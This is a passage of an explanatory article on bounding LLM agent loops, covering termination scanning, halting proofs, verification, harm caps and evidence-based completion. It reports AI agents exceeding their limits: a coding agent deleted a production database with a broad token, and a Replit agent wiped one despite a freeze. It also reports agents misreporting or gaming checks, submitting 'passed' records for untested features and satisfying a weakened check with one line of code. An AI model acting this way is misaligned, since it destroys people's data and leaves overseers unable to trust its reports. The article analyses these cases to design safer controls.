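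3. It drops harmless loops, such as those that read a file page by page, and checks whether an effective bound covers each of the rest.
4. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, looks at the remaining cases and may only remove some of them.

The researchers applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 agent projects from GitHub, with about 33 million lines of code in total. The first three stages left 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers then read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, so about 92 per cent of the reports were correct.

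| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that loops back without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

One of the 68 is in a customer-service assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for other developers. One of its functions calls the model inside a `while True` loop, which never ends by itself. The function returns if the reply contains a tool call or text. If the reply is empty, it adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. The code doesn't count these attempts or limit how long they may take. A step counter outside the function wouldn't stop the loop, because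 the program doesn't get back to that counter until the model gives a reply that isn't empty.

This loop would run long only if the model kept returning empty replies. The conversation also grows with each attempt, so the provider would probably eventually reject it as too long. If each reminder takes about ten tokens and the model accepts 200,000, that could happen after about 20,000 calls. In the same situation, Joshi's program asks again at most twice for most models, then reports a failure.

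A confirmed failure in this study means that two people read the code and found a path without a limit. They did not have to see a run continue forever, and some of these loops may never have run for long in practice.

The 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of the sample, but this is not an estimate of how common the fault is, because IAL-Scan misses cases. To look for misses, Hou and colleagues gave the same task to a general coding agent and a plain language model, then checked 239 places that only those two had flagged. They found 7 more real failures. They ran this comparison only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found candidates, and did not search the other 6,285 for failures that IAL-Scan's first three stages had overlooked.

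The fourth stage also misses real failures, and which ones it misses varies from run to run. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, the reports covered 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. With other models in place of GPT-5.5, they covered between 41 and 54.

IAL-Scan also accepts a framework's default limit or a limit whose value comes from a configuration file. Someone could later change either one, so the absence of a report does not prove that a project terminates.

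The study does not cover loops that make no progress. The refund agent that keeps guessing order numbers until its 50 steps run out does nothing useful, but it has an effective bound, so it is not the kind of loop IAL-Scan is designed to report. Whether a repeated action is pointless depends on what the text means, which is generally not visible in the code.

Based on their findings, Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks both include default budgets covering the whole path, including handovers to other agents, and warn developers about loops that no limit covers. They also recommend that developers cap retries as well as steps, and limit the size of the stored conversation.

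### Retries and deadlines in one program

Retries, the most common pattern in the table, can cause trouble even when every retry has a limit. Joshi found this in Crewroom, a desktop program he built for running agents. He placed a relay between Crewroom and the model provider that answered every request with an "overloaded" error.

The part of Crewroom that sends requests tries three times before it gives up. The main loop then waits and calls that part again, for six rounds in all. The two limits multiply, so the program sent 18 requests. In all three test runs it gave up after about 260 seconds. The guarantee held because the run ended, but the program broke Joshi's own rule that no part should retry a failure that another part has already retried.

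A builder who overlooked this would get the time bound wrong. If the shop's controller retried in the same way, and each of the 18 attempts took the full 120 seconds and only the last succeeded, a step could last 2,460 seconds. Fifty steps could then take 34 hours 10 minutes instead of 5 hours 50 minutes, not counting the pauses between rounds. Joshi recommends one limit on the whole episode, counted from the first failure until an answer arrives. Crewroom's limit is about ten minutes when a person is watching and an hour or more when nobody is.

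During the overload, Crewroom showed the user the wrong stopping time because it calculated that time from the ten-minute deadline alone. The limit of six rounds took effect first, and the program stopped about five minutes before the displayed time. In another mode, it displayed a stopping time of 60 minutes but stopped after less than five.

The user couldn't see the total number of attempts either. The display restarted its count in each round and never went beyond "2 of 3", while the log recorded a failure "after 3 attempts". A worst case calculated from the log would have been wrong by a factor of six.

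Joshi scored Crewroom against a checklist of 30 items. It passed 11 and failed 14, and he did not test the other 5. He wrote the program, the checklist and the scoring rules, and nobody else repeated the tests. His results therefore can't show how common these faults are in other programs, though a builder has little reason to invent failures in his own product.

He also counted events in the logs of one person's use of Crewroom over about three weeks. The logs, which are incomplete, record 320 completed runs, 40 that the person stopped and 3 that ended at the step limit.

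## Why a halting proof says nothing about the model's outputs

A shop owner who hears that the refund agent provably stops might conclude that it is also less likely to pay the wrong person. That doesn't follow, for a reason that fits in four lines:

1. If every step ends, the controller halts within 50 steps for every sequence of replies the model could write.
2. Some of those sequences produce a correct refund, and others produce a fraudulent one.
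3. The controller therefore halts in both cases.
4. A fact that holds in both cases cannot show which case has occurred, or how often each occurs.

The first line is the termination theorem for the refund controller. One example of each kind of run is enough to prove the second line.

### Two runs of equal length

In the cracked-kettle run, the £40 went back to the card used for the order. A stranger could find the order number on a discarded parcel label, send the same complaint and ask for the money on "my new card". If the refund tool accepts a card number, the model may then read the order, refund £40 to the stranger's card, send an email and write a summary.

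Both runs take four steps. In both, the counter falls from 50 to 46 and the controller records "finished". The runs differ in the customer's message and in what the model writes, including the card number in the refund call. The halting proof doesn't use the message or anything the model writes.

The same point holds for probabilities. Suppose the owner believes that 2 per cent of runs pay the wrong person, and then learns that the controller always halts. Bad runs halt with probability 1 and so do good ones, so Bayes' rule gives

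```
0.02 × 1 / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.02
```

and the owner should still believe 2 per cent. If the owner replaced the model with one that someone had trained to rob the shop, the proof would go through without a single change.

The step limit rules out some harm, since a fraud that needs more steps than the limit allows cannot be completed in one run. The log may also show how well a run went. A run that ended with "step limit reached" probably went worse than one that ended with "finished", but the halting proof adds nothing to that evidence.

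### Stopping early and answering well

A cleverer stopping rule might tell us something about output quality, even though the proof does not. Shrivastava tested this with his drafting loop on 60 questions from HotpotQA, a public collection of questions that require facts from several passages. He generated all six rounds of drafts once for each question and applied every stopping rule to those same drafts, so differences between rules could not come from chance variation in the writing.

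A language model scored the drafts from 0 to 1. The score combined four measures, including whether the answer was faithful to the passages and whether it was relevant to the question. Always running six rounds scored 0.670 on average, which is the baseline for the other rules in the table.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | baseline | baseline |
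| Stop when drafts barely change | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Combined rule, which also consults the judge | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round (oracle) | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The six practical rules produced answers of nearly the same quality at very different costs. The cheapest rule, which returns the first draft, scored highest of the six. The critic apparently never approved a draft before the last round. Consulting the judge every round more than doubled the cost without improving the answers.

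The rule that stops when drafts barely change lost 0.004 points, well within the noise. Shrivastava also tested for a loss of 0.02 or more, but the scores were too noisy to rule one out, so the result doesn't show that the rule leaves scores unchanged.

The oracle in the last row is not a usable rule, because it picks the highest-scoring draft after all six have been scored. Shrivastava concludes that each question has a much better round, which no available signal can be used to identify. Some of that gap is probably luck, because the judge scored each draft only once, and the same score was used to choose the draft and to report its quality. If all six drafts were equally good and the judge's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would still be about 0.115 above the average.

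One of his examples shows why a rule that measures change cannot find the best draft. The question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer was no. The draft grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds, and the rule then stopped the process because the meaning had barely changed for two rounds. The score had fallen from 0.64 to 0.62 in the last round. A model would trigger the rule just as quickly by repeating a wrong answer as by repeating a right one.

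The experiment is small, and its 8-billion-parameter model is weak by 2026 standards. The same model wrote, criticised and judged the drafts, so it may make the same mistakes when judging as when writing. HotpotQA answers are short and the first draft is often good enough, so further rounds might improve a long report more than they improved these answers.

### The argument for machines that halt

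Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose a closer connection between halting and good behaviour. They developed the argument further in a journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is a program that turns an input into an output.
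2. Someone has written a judge function, also a program, that returns "true" if an output is acceptable for a given input. Every input has at least one acceptable output, and at least one pair of input and output is unacceptable.
3. A system is aligned if the judge function returns "true" for its output on every input.
4. No program can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned in this sense.
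5. If a system always halts, the judge function can check its output, and the question becomes decidable.
6. Builders should therefore make systems that are guaranteed to halt, and assemble them from parts with proven properties, instead of training an arbitrary system and checking it afterwards.

The fourth step applies Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others do not, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

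*SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), proves that no checker can always tell whether an agent is dangerous. Suppose an agent is instructed to simulate any given program M, then delete all files if and only if M halts. The agent is dangerous exactly when M halts, so a checker that was always right would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Melo and colleagues also give an informal proof that uses a self-defeating program like D in the halting problem.

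A judge function that needs the finished output can never return a verdict on a run that never halts. Once a run halts, the judge function can check the output, and a filter can replace an unacceptable output with a fixed acceptable one. For the shop, that might be "A member of staff will look at your request." Every output that leaves the system then passes the check, even if the model is unreliable. Melo and colleagues can prove this without analysing the model, but the proof requires that the run halts.

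However, the judge function would have to check every tool call before the controller ran it. In the fraudulent run, the money left in step 2, so a check on the summary in step 4 would come too late.

Melo and colleagues concede that halting makes alignment decidable but does not produce it. They also point out that the same construction can make a system provably misaligned, by altering the outputs of any halting program until they fail the check. That system also halts, which again shows that halting is independent of alignment.

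The journal version also suggests building the halt into the system's goals by subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. Melo and colleagues say this mathematically guarantees eventual halting, but the guarantee holds only if the system pursues the goal its builders wrote down and can escape further penalties by stopping. They have just shown that whether an arbitrary system pursues its stated goal is undecidable. A counter in the controller avoids this circularity because it doesn't depend on which goal the system pursues.

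### From one halted run to every input

A halted run can be judged, but alignment as Melo and colleagues define it concerns every input. A guarantee that each run halts is not enough to make that question decidable, as a short program demonstrates:

```
program(n):
    simulate M for n operations
    if M has finished: refund every order
    otherwise: refund nothing
```

This program halts for every number n, and it refunds every order on some input if and only if M eventually halts. Anyone who could decide whether any given program of this kind behaves well on every input could therefore solve the halting problem. The fifth step fails if inputs can be arbitrarily large.

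Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove a similar result for transformer encoders in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. A transformer encoder is a neural network that computes a number from a text, using the same basic mechanism as a language model. It always finishes, in a time that depends on its size and the length of the text. But for one class of these encoders, no algorithm can decide whether there is a text that produces a given output.

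The question becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length or if the network calculates with a fixed number of bits, as networks on real computers do. The worst case is still extremely hard under either condition, and Sälzer and colleagues call the general fixed-bit problem practically intractable.

Melo and colleagues assume a fixed input length when they first describe how to check a system. With L bits of input there are 2^L cases, and in principle someone can run the judge function on each. They leave this condition out of their general claim that if halting is decidable, other properties are too.

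A fixed cap on elementary computer operations would restore the condition, because a program cannot read more symbols than it has operations for. The shop's limit of 50 steps does not cap operations, because a single step may bring in a tool result of any length. The builder must therefore also limit the size of what the model reads.

Writing the judge function is a separate difficulty, because its inputs may not contain enough information to tell whether an output is correct. Suppose two customers send identical messages about a cracked kettle, but one of the kettles is fine. If the agent issues the same refund to both, a judge function that receives only the message and the refund must return the same verdict each time, and one verdict will be wrong. A photograph might help, but someone would have to write a function that can tell a genuine photograph from a fake.

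Melo and colleagues assume that a judge function exists and acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty. The shop could use a second trained model instead, but Melo and colleagues note that such filters lack provable guarantees. The shop could then promise only that each output had passed the second model's check.

### Undecidable in general, provable in particular

Rice's theorem does not make every guarantee about an agent impossible. Shi and colleagues come close to saying it does when they write that undecidability "renders risk pre-quantification impossible", but their theorem, like the halting problem, does not rule out proofs about a particular agent.

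The agent in their example, which simulates M and then deletes all files, needs a tool that can delete files. If the shop's controller offers no such tool, and no other tool can do the same job, the model cannot delete anything, and a builder can establish this without predicting the model's outputs. A builder can also estimate a risk without a method that decides every case, by measuring how often the harmful event occurs.

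Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive system "infallibly, completely, and tractably". A builder can give up one of these three properties. A method that sometimes returns "unknown" is incomplete, but its definite answers can all be correct, and a method based on samples accepts a small chance of error. His result also concerns unlimited inputs or the class of all finite hardware configurations, whereas the shop runs one system on one configuration.

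For a fixed network with a maximum input length, the question is decidable in principle, because someone could try every input. The numbers make this hopeless for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens is

```
100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000
```

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to check every input before it can give a guarantee. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. The only way to avoid checking every input is to look inside the network and reason about many inputs at once.

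### What network verification can prove

Verification tools bound a network's output by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes their sum and their difference, and its second layer adds those two results. The sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, so the tool can conclude that the output lies between −4 and 4. This bound takes only a few additions to compute, and it holds for every possible pair of inputs in the range, of which there are infinitely many.

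The bound is correct but loose. The output is always 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but simple ranges ignore how the two intermediate results are related. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses this example to explain why better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs. If the bounds are still too loose to settle the question, a complete verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. For ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit turns negative values into zero, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

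Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. In a typical problem, the tool must prove that an image classifier gives the same label after any small change to the pixels. Other problems concern aircraft collision avoidance or whether a network's predictions for a power grid respect the grid's physical limits. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one, which sensibly discourages false guarantees.

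The two networks in the problem set devoted to transformers are much smaller than a language model. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, because the people who proposed them deliberately made them small. Each classifies about 60 per cent of its images correctly. The language model in Shrivastava's experiment is roughly 100,000 times larger.

Some of the progress in 2026 came from managing memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a network's weights between two graphics processors and obtained a complete proof for a larger network, which sorts small photographs into 100 categories. They found that complete verification uses less memory for the weights than for the other values it must store for each unit. Agarwal and colleagues instead approximate a one-layer transformer with a simpler mathematical model. Their method builds a table with a row and a column for every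 text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would have about 10¹⁰ rows and as many columns.

Besides size, verification is difficult because it requires a precise statement to prove, and "the refund goes to someone who deserves it" is not precise. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that if we could fully formalise correctness, we probably wouldn't need a neural network. Narrower properties, such as not using sensitive information to decide who gets credit, are easier to formalise.

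### A bound for one prompt

Researchers can prove more about large language models if they accept weaker guarantees. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes one prompt at a time and calculates bounds on the probability that the response passes a fixed check. The check can be any deterministic program that reads the complete response, such as a search for a private email address.

The program starts with an empty response. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so one call to the model produces a branch for each token. The program then repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished branch. When a branch forms a complete response, the program runs the check on it and records the branch's probability under "pass" or "fail".

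Suppose that after some time the probabilities of the passing responses add up to 0.90, those of the failing responses to 0.03 and those of the unresolved branches to 0.07. The probability of a pass then lies between 0.90 and 0.97. These bounds are proved rather than estimated from samples, and they hold no matter when the user stops the program. Running the program longer narrows the range.

Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on tests for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. They call a prompt risky if the model's probability of giving a passing response is below a chosen threshold. Their method certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. A related method in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks properties over a bounded part of the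 text-generation process.

These bounds would cover one reply by the refund agent, not a whole run, because every prompt after the first depends on what the tools return. The method also needs the model's raw probabilities, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only what the check tests. The fraudulent £40 refund would pass any check that tested only whether the tool call was valid and the amount was no larger than the price.

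### What 3,000 clean tests show

The shop can also test the complete agent and count its mistakes. The step limit helps here, because a test run that hung or looped forever would never produce a result. Suppose the shop runs 3,000 independent trials and finds no wrong refunds. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

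```
(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.000998, or about 0.1 per cent
```

The shop would see 3,000 clean trials less than 5 per cent of the time if the true rate of wrong refunds were above one in 1,000. The true rate may well be lower, but the tests cannot show that it is. If the shop handles 200,000 requests a year, the test results are consistent with about 200 wrong refunds. To lower the bound from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the shop would need about three million clean trials.

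The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. If the reviewers miss half of the wrong refunds, the bound doubles to about 0.2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester gets 3,000 trials by writing 30 complaints and making 100 small variations of each, the variations of a complaint may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the bound rises to 9.5 per cent.

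The result also applies only to the model that the shop tested. If the provider replaces it with a new version, the shop has to test again, while the halting proof still holds. The bound covers only requests drawn from the same distribution as the tests. A fraudster who finds a message that works every time will keep sending it, and a test set of 3,000 ordinary complaints from last year may contain nothing like it.

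## Failures that happen before the limit is reached

In the fraudulent run, the refund agent paid £40 to a stranger in step 2, with 48 steps still unused. The shop cannot prevent this by lowering the limit, because an honest refund takes the same four steps. A run that halts on time can still fail in at least six ways:

| Failure | Example from the shop | Effect of a 50-step limit |
|---|---|---|
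| One irreversible action | The agent deletes the order records in step 2 | None |
| Many small harmful actions | It refunds £20 to the same stranger in every step | Caps the number of refunds |
| Wrong result | It refunds the wrong order | None |
| False report of success | It tells the customer the money is on its way, but the refund call failed | None |
| Stopping too early | It closes the case with one of two broken items unrefunded | None, or makes it more likely |
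| Harm by several agents together | The refund agent and a complaints agent both pay for the same kettle | Caps each agent's steps separately |

### Steps times harm per step

A step limit reduces harm only in combination with a limit on what one step can do:

```
total harm ≤ number of steps × greatest harm per step
```

If the controller allows one refund per step and rejects any refund above £200, 50 steps can cost the shop at most 50 × £200 = £10,000. Without the £200 cap, a single step could cost any amount the payment service accepts.

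To prove the relation, write H(i) for the harm done by the end of step i, with H(0) = 0, and suppose that no step can add more than h. The total after n steps is the sum of what each step added:

```
H(n) = [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + ... + [H(n) − H(n−1)] ≤ n × h
```

The value of h must hold whatever happened earlier in the run. This is easy to ensure for money, since a refund of £200 costs £200 in any circumstances, but harder for information. Reading a customer's address harms nobody, and neither does sending an ordinary email, yet emailing the address to someone who is stalking that customer could do great harm. A builder who assesses each tool on its own would set h too low.

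The £10,000 maximum loss also depends on the rule of one refund per step, because a reply could otherwise contain several refund calls. It covers only one run, so a fraudster who can start ten runs a day could cost the shop up to £100,000 a day.

A direct limit on the harmful action usually gives a much tighter bound. If the controller never refunds more than the customer paid for an order, refunds on the kettle order can total at most £40, however many steps the agent takes. This bound is 250 times lower than the one from the step limit. The step limit is still useful for costs that grow with every step, such as the model provider's fees.

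A limit on single actions doesn't limit the total effect of many small ones. Suppose a clerk must approve every refund above £100. An agent could issue 50 refunds of £99, worth £4,950 in total, without needing approval. To prevent this, the controller has to keep a running total for each order, customer or day.

### One call that deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes rental management software. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, founder Jer Crane said that the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it made a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. An AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage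 at 30 hours.

Railway published its own account without naming the customer. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call Railway's delete function. Nobody had told it to delete a database. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and the function deleted data immediately, with no undo. The call also made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

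A limit of one step or ten seconds would still have allowed this deletion, because a single step could do so much harm. To reduce that harm, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through this route would remain reversible for 48 hours. A mistaken call may still interrupt a service, but the owner now has time to notice it and restore the data.

Before the incident, Railway's dashboard already had the 48-hour delay and customers could create narrower tokens, but the agent took a route that had neither protection. A limit on harm fails when one path bypasses it, as do the step counters described in earlier sections. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent and the broad token, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broad token the easiest one to pick.

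A similar failure preceded the PocketOS case. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by Replit had wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This account comes from social media posts by Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent. The project was under a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, but the freeze evidently did not block the deletion.

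### Which limits a controller can enforce

A controller can enforce a limit if it can tell, before an action runs, whether the action would break it. The controller has the tool call and the log of the run so far, so it can apply rules such as these:

- The agent may use only the tools on a fixed list. The list offers much less protection if it includes a tool that runs arbitrary commands, because such a tool can do the work of many others.
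- No refund may exceed £200 or the price in the order record.
- No order may receive two refunds, and no customer may receive more than three in a month.
- A clerk must approve any action that the shop cannot undo.

Approval can fail when one reply contains several tool calls. Suppose the model requests a refund and an email announcing it. If the controller holds only the refund, the email goes out while the clerk is still deciding, and the customer reads about a refund that the clerk may reject. The controller has to hold both calls until the clerk decides.

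Rules can also require certain work to be done before a task is closed. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), the controller does not close a phase of a software project unless the log contains the required reviews. If an agent wrote files in that phase, the controller also requires a clean security scan. After three automatic repair attempts, it passes the problem to a person. Such a rule can establish that a review took place, but not that the reviewer did it well.

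The controller cannot apply the rule "The customer deserves this refund" because its inputs, like the judge function's, do not show whether the kettle arrived cracked. It cannot apply "The email is honest" for the same reason. The shop can come closer to ensuring honesty by sending a standard email in which the controller fills in the amount from the payment service's confirmation. The email then cannot misstate the amount, but the model can no longer write a personal reply to an upset customer.

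The shop can instead let a clerk decide, who can look at a photograph and call the customer. The controller can guarantee that no large refund is paid without the clerk's approval, but not that the clerk thought about it. At 200,000 requests a year, sending 5 per cent to a clerk means about 27 decisions a day, which one person can probably make with care. Sending all of them means about 550 a day, and the clerk would soon approve them out of habit.

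### Several agents, each within its limits

Suppose the shop adds a complaints agent, which can also pay compensation up to the price of an order. A customer with a cracked kettle writes to both agents and receives £40 from each. Neither agent has broken a rule, and testing each one separately would not have revealed the fault. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers that all work as designed, and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. Here the check belongs in the payment service, which receives both agents' requests and can keep one total for each order.

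Agents can also lead each other to a wrong result without taking any harmful action. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. In one group, the agents criticised each other's estimates for a fixed number of rounds, and on one question the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A limit on rounds ends such a discussion on time but does not correct its conclusion.

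The bound on harm also grows with the number of agents. If the shop ran 100 refund agents at once, each with its own bound of £10,000, the bound for the group would be £1,000,000. For any group, the bound is the number of agents times the steps per agent times the harm per step. The harm per step would be hard to cap if the agents could reach another company's systems.

### How many failures concern stopping

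The best-known attempt to count the ways in which agents fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which covers systems of several cooperating agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, worked with six expert annotators to define 14 types of failure. The latest version of their data contains 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks, which a language model labelled. Three of the 14 types concern stopping:

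| Type of failure | Share of failures | What a step limit does |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Ends the repetition, but leaves the task unfinished |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Ends the run |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Nothing, or makes it more common |
| The other 11 types together | 65.7% | Nothing directly |

About a third of the failures (34.3 per cent) therefore concern stopping. A step limit acts on 28.1 per cent of all failures, but it does not fully solve all of them. If the agent had finished the task and carried on, cutting it off solves the problem. If it was repeating a useless search, the limit saves money, but the customer still has no refund. The other types of failure include disobeying the task's instructions (11.8 per cent) and wrongly approving a faulty result (9.1 per cent).

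These shares describe only the systems in the sample, and the labelling model will have made some mistakes. A step limit does not prevent verification failures, which strongly predicted task failure when *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that diagnose faults.

Other classifications also include many failures that a step limit does not address. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces failures to incorrect reasoning and to agents that agree too soon, ignore corrections or fail to recover from errors. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found four recurring patterns in 900 runs, and loops were only part of one. Which failures occur also depends on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different owners and keep their own records. Its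 classification has no equivalent of repeated steps, but it does have one for stopping too early, in which an agent files its result while still waiting for another agent's answer.

### Stopping too early

A step limit can itself stop a run before its work is finished. If the shop's run ends after the refund but before the email, the customer receives £40 without an explanation. If the agent sends the email first, the customer may be promised money that isn't sent. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reserves part of the run's budget so that an agent that reaches its spending limit can still leave a written handover for whoever continues the work.

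More often, the model declares the task complete too soon. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes that the controller accept "complete" only with a certificate, a structured list that links every required claim in the answer to the tool results that support it. For the shop, the claim "refunded £40 on this order" would have to point to the payment service's confirmation. An ordinary program then checks that the tool call is in the log, that it succeeded, and that it concerns the right order and date. The program also repeats any calculation the claim rests on. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

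Liu tested this on invented data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two dates. Some runs started before the agent had the evidence it needed. An existing controller with a built-in critic ended 40 of 66 such runs too early, and the certificate method ended none too early. A method that never accepted an answer would also end no runs too early, so the number of properly completed tasks matters too. The certificate method completed 97 of 132, against 92 for the existing controller. It needed about 0.9 more decisions per run and cost about a quarter of a US cent more.

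Asking a language model to review the whole log worked less well. The model let 18 of the 66 incomplete runs end, and it failed to end 21 of 66 runs that had all the evidence they needed.

Liu planted the faults deliberately, and many of them match a particular check in the program, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the method would catch faults nobody anticipated. However, the method also stopped all 18 early endings in three fault types that were new to the second experiment, while the existing controller let 6 through.

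When a controller requires evidence before it accepts "complete", the model can no longer end a run just by claiming to be finished. If the evidence never arrives, the model may keep trying, and only a limit will end the run. A controller that requires evidence therefore also needs a limit, and a run that reaches the limit should count as unfinished.

### Accepting "done" only on evidence

False reports of success are hard to notice because nothing appears to have gone wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of agents, found that faulty runs often finish without any clear error. During development of the engineering system in *Nidus* (2026), an agent submitted records marked "passed" for features it had never tested. Some controllers still rely on the model to report when it has finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an open-source controller that DeepSeek published in August 2026.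 Its documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent check for later.

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for coding agents that treats words such as "tested", "reviewed" and "done" as claims. The controller moves work to the next stage only if it has evidence that a program can check and that belongs to the current version of the code. If the agent edits a file after a test has passed, the test has to run again.

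One experiment planted faults in programming tasks and counted how often the work passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 cases with a plain loop given a comparable computing budget, and in 2 with the full method, which required a reviewer's approval before moving on. A third version, with a reviewer whose approval was not required, had 14 such cases. Making the review binding seems to help, although the full method improved on the plain loop by only 1.6 percentage points. The experiment used 24 tasks and one family of models.

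*Loop Engineering* (2026) points out that a passing test, a successful build and a healthy running service each support a different claim, and none can substitute for another. The builder has to list in advance which claims must hold before the task counts as done.

Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, shows exactly how much depends on that list. A planning model first turns the goal into a series of stages, each with a check that a program can run. Deng then proves that the system never reports success falsely, under these assumptions:

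1. If a check passes, the condition it tests really holds.
2. The controller reaches "done" only through checks that ran and passed.
3. The conditions on the way to "done" together imply the goal.

The second assumption implies that a run ending in "done" passed every check on its path. The first then implies that every tested condition holds, and the third implies that the goal holds. Careful programming can ensure the second assumption, but the third depends on whether the planning model interpreted the goal correctly.

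Deng's controller falsely reported success in ten of 1,050 runs (0.95 per cent), compared with 8.10 per cent and 25.05 per cent for two earlier designs, each also run 1,050 times. Deng attributes the ten cases to plans that did not cover the whole goal. This also happened in an earlier trial, where the task was to write a function that rejects several kinds of dangerous file path. The plan reduced this list to a single check that the function raises an error, which the agent satisfied with one line of code. The controller followed its rules in reporting success, but a separate test found that the function did not do what the task required.

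The shop could make the same mistake. If its plan for "resolve the complaint" requires only that the payment service confirmed a refund and that the customer received an email, the fraudulent run passes both checks.

### What the evidence leaves unchecked

Checks can be faulty without giving any sign of it. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined 57 agent loops from their own published catalogue and found 47 checks that would pass even if the thing they were meant to examine did not exist. For example, a check that a report contains no errors passes if the agent deletes the report. One of their checks, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations that resembled those on its list of real cases, so it never examined an invented one in an unfamiliar format.

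After being repaired, the checks rejected all 209 deliberately damaged results in a test. Without further changes, they then accepted 23.3 per cent of results with new kinds of damage. The first test had used the same kinds of damage that guided the repairs, so it showed only that the checks could catch those kinds.

A strict check can also fail if it relies on information from the agent. When the shop's controller compares a refund with the price, it must read the price from the order record. If it uses a price that the model wrote into the tool call, the model can make any refund pass.

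Repeated attempts make a weak check worse. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 2 per cent of bad results, and the agent submits a new bad result after every rejection. If the check's errors are independent, the probability that one gets through within 50 attempts is

```
1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64
```

or about 64 per cent. A higher step limit gives the agent more chances to finish the task properly, but also more chances to get a bad result accepted.

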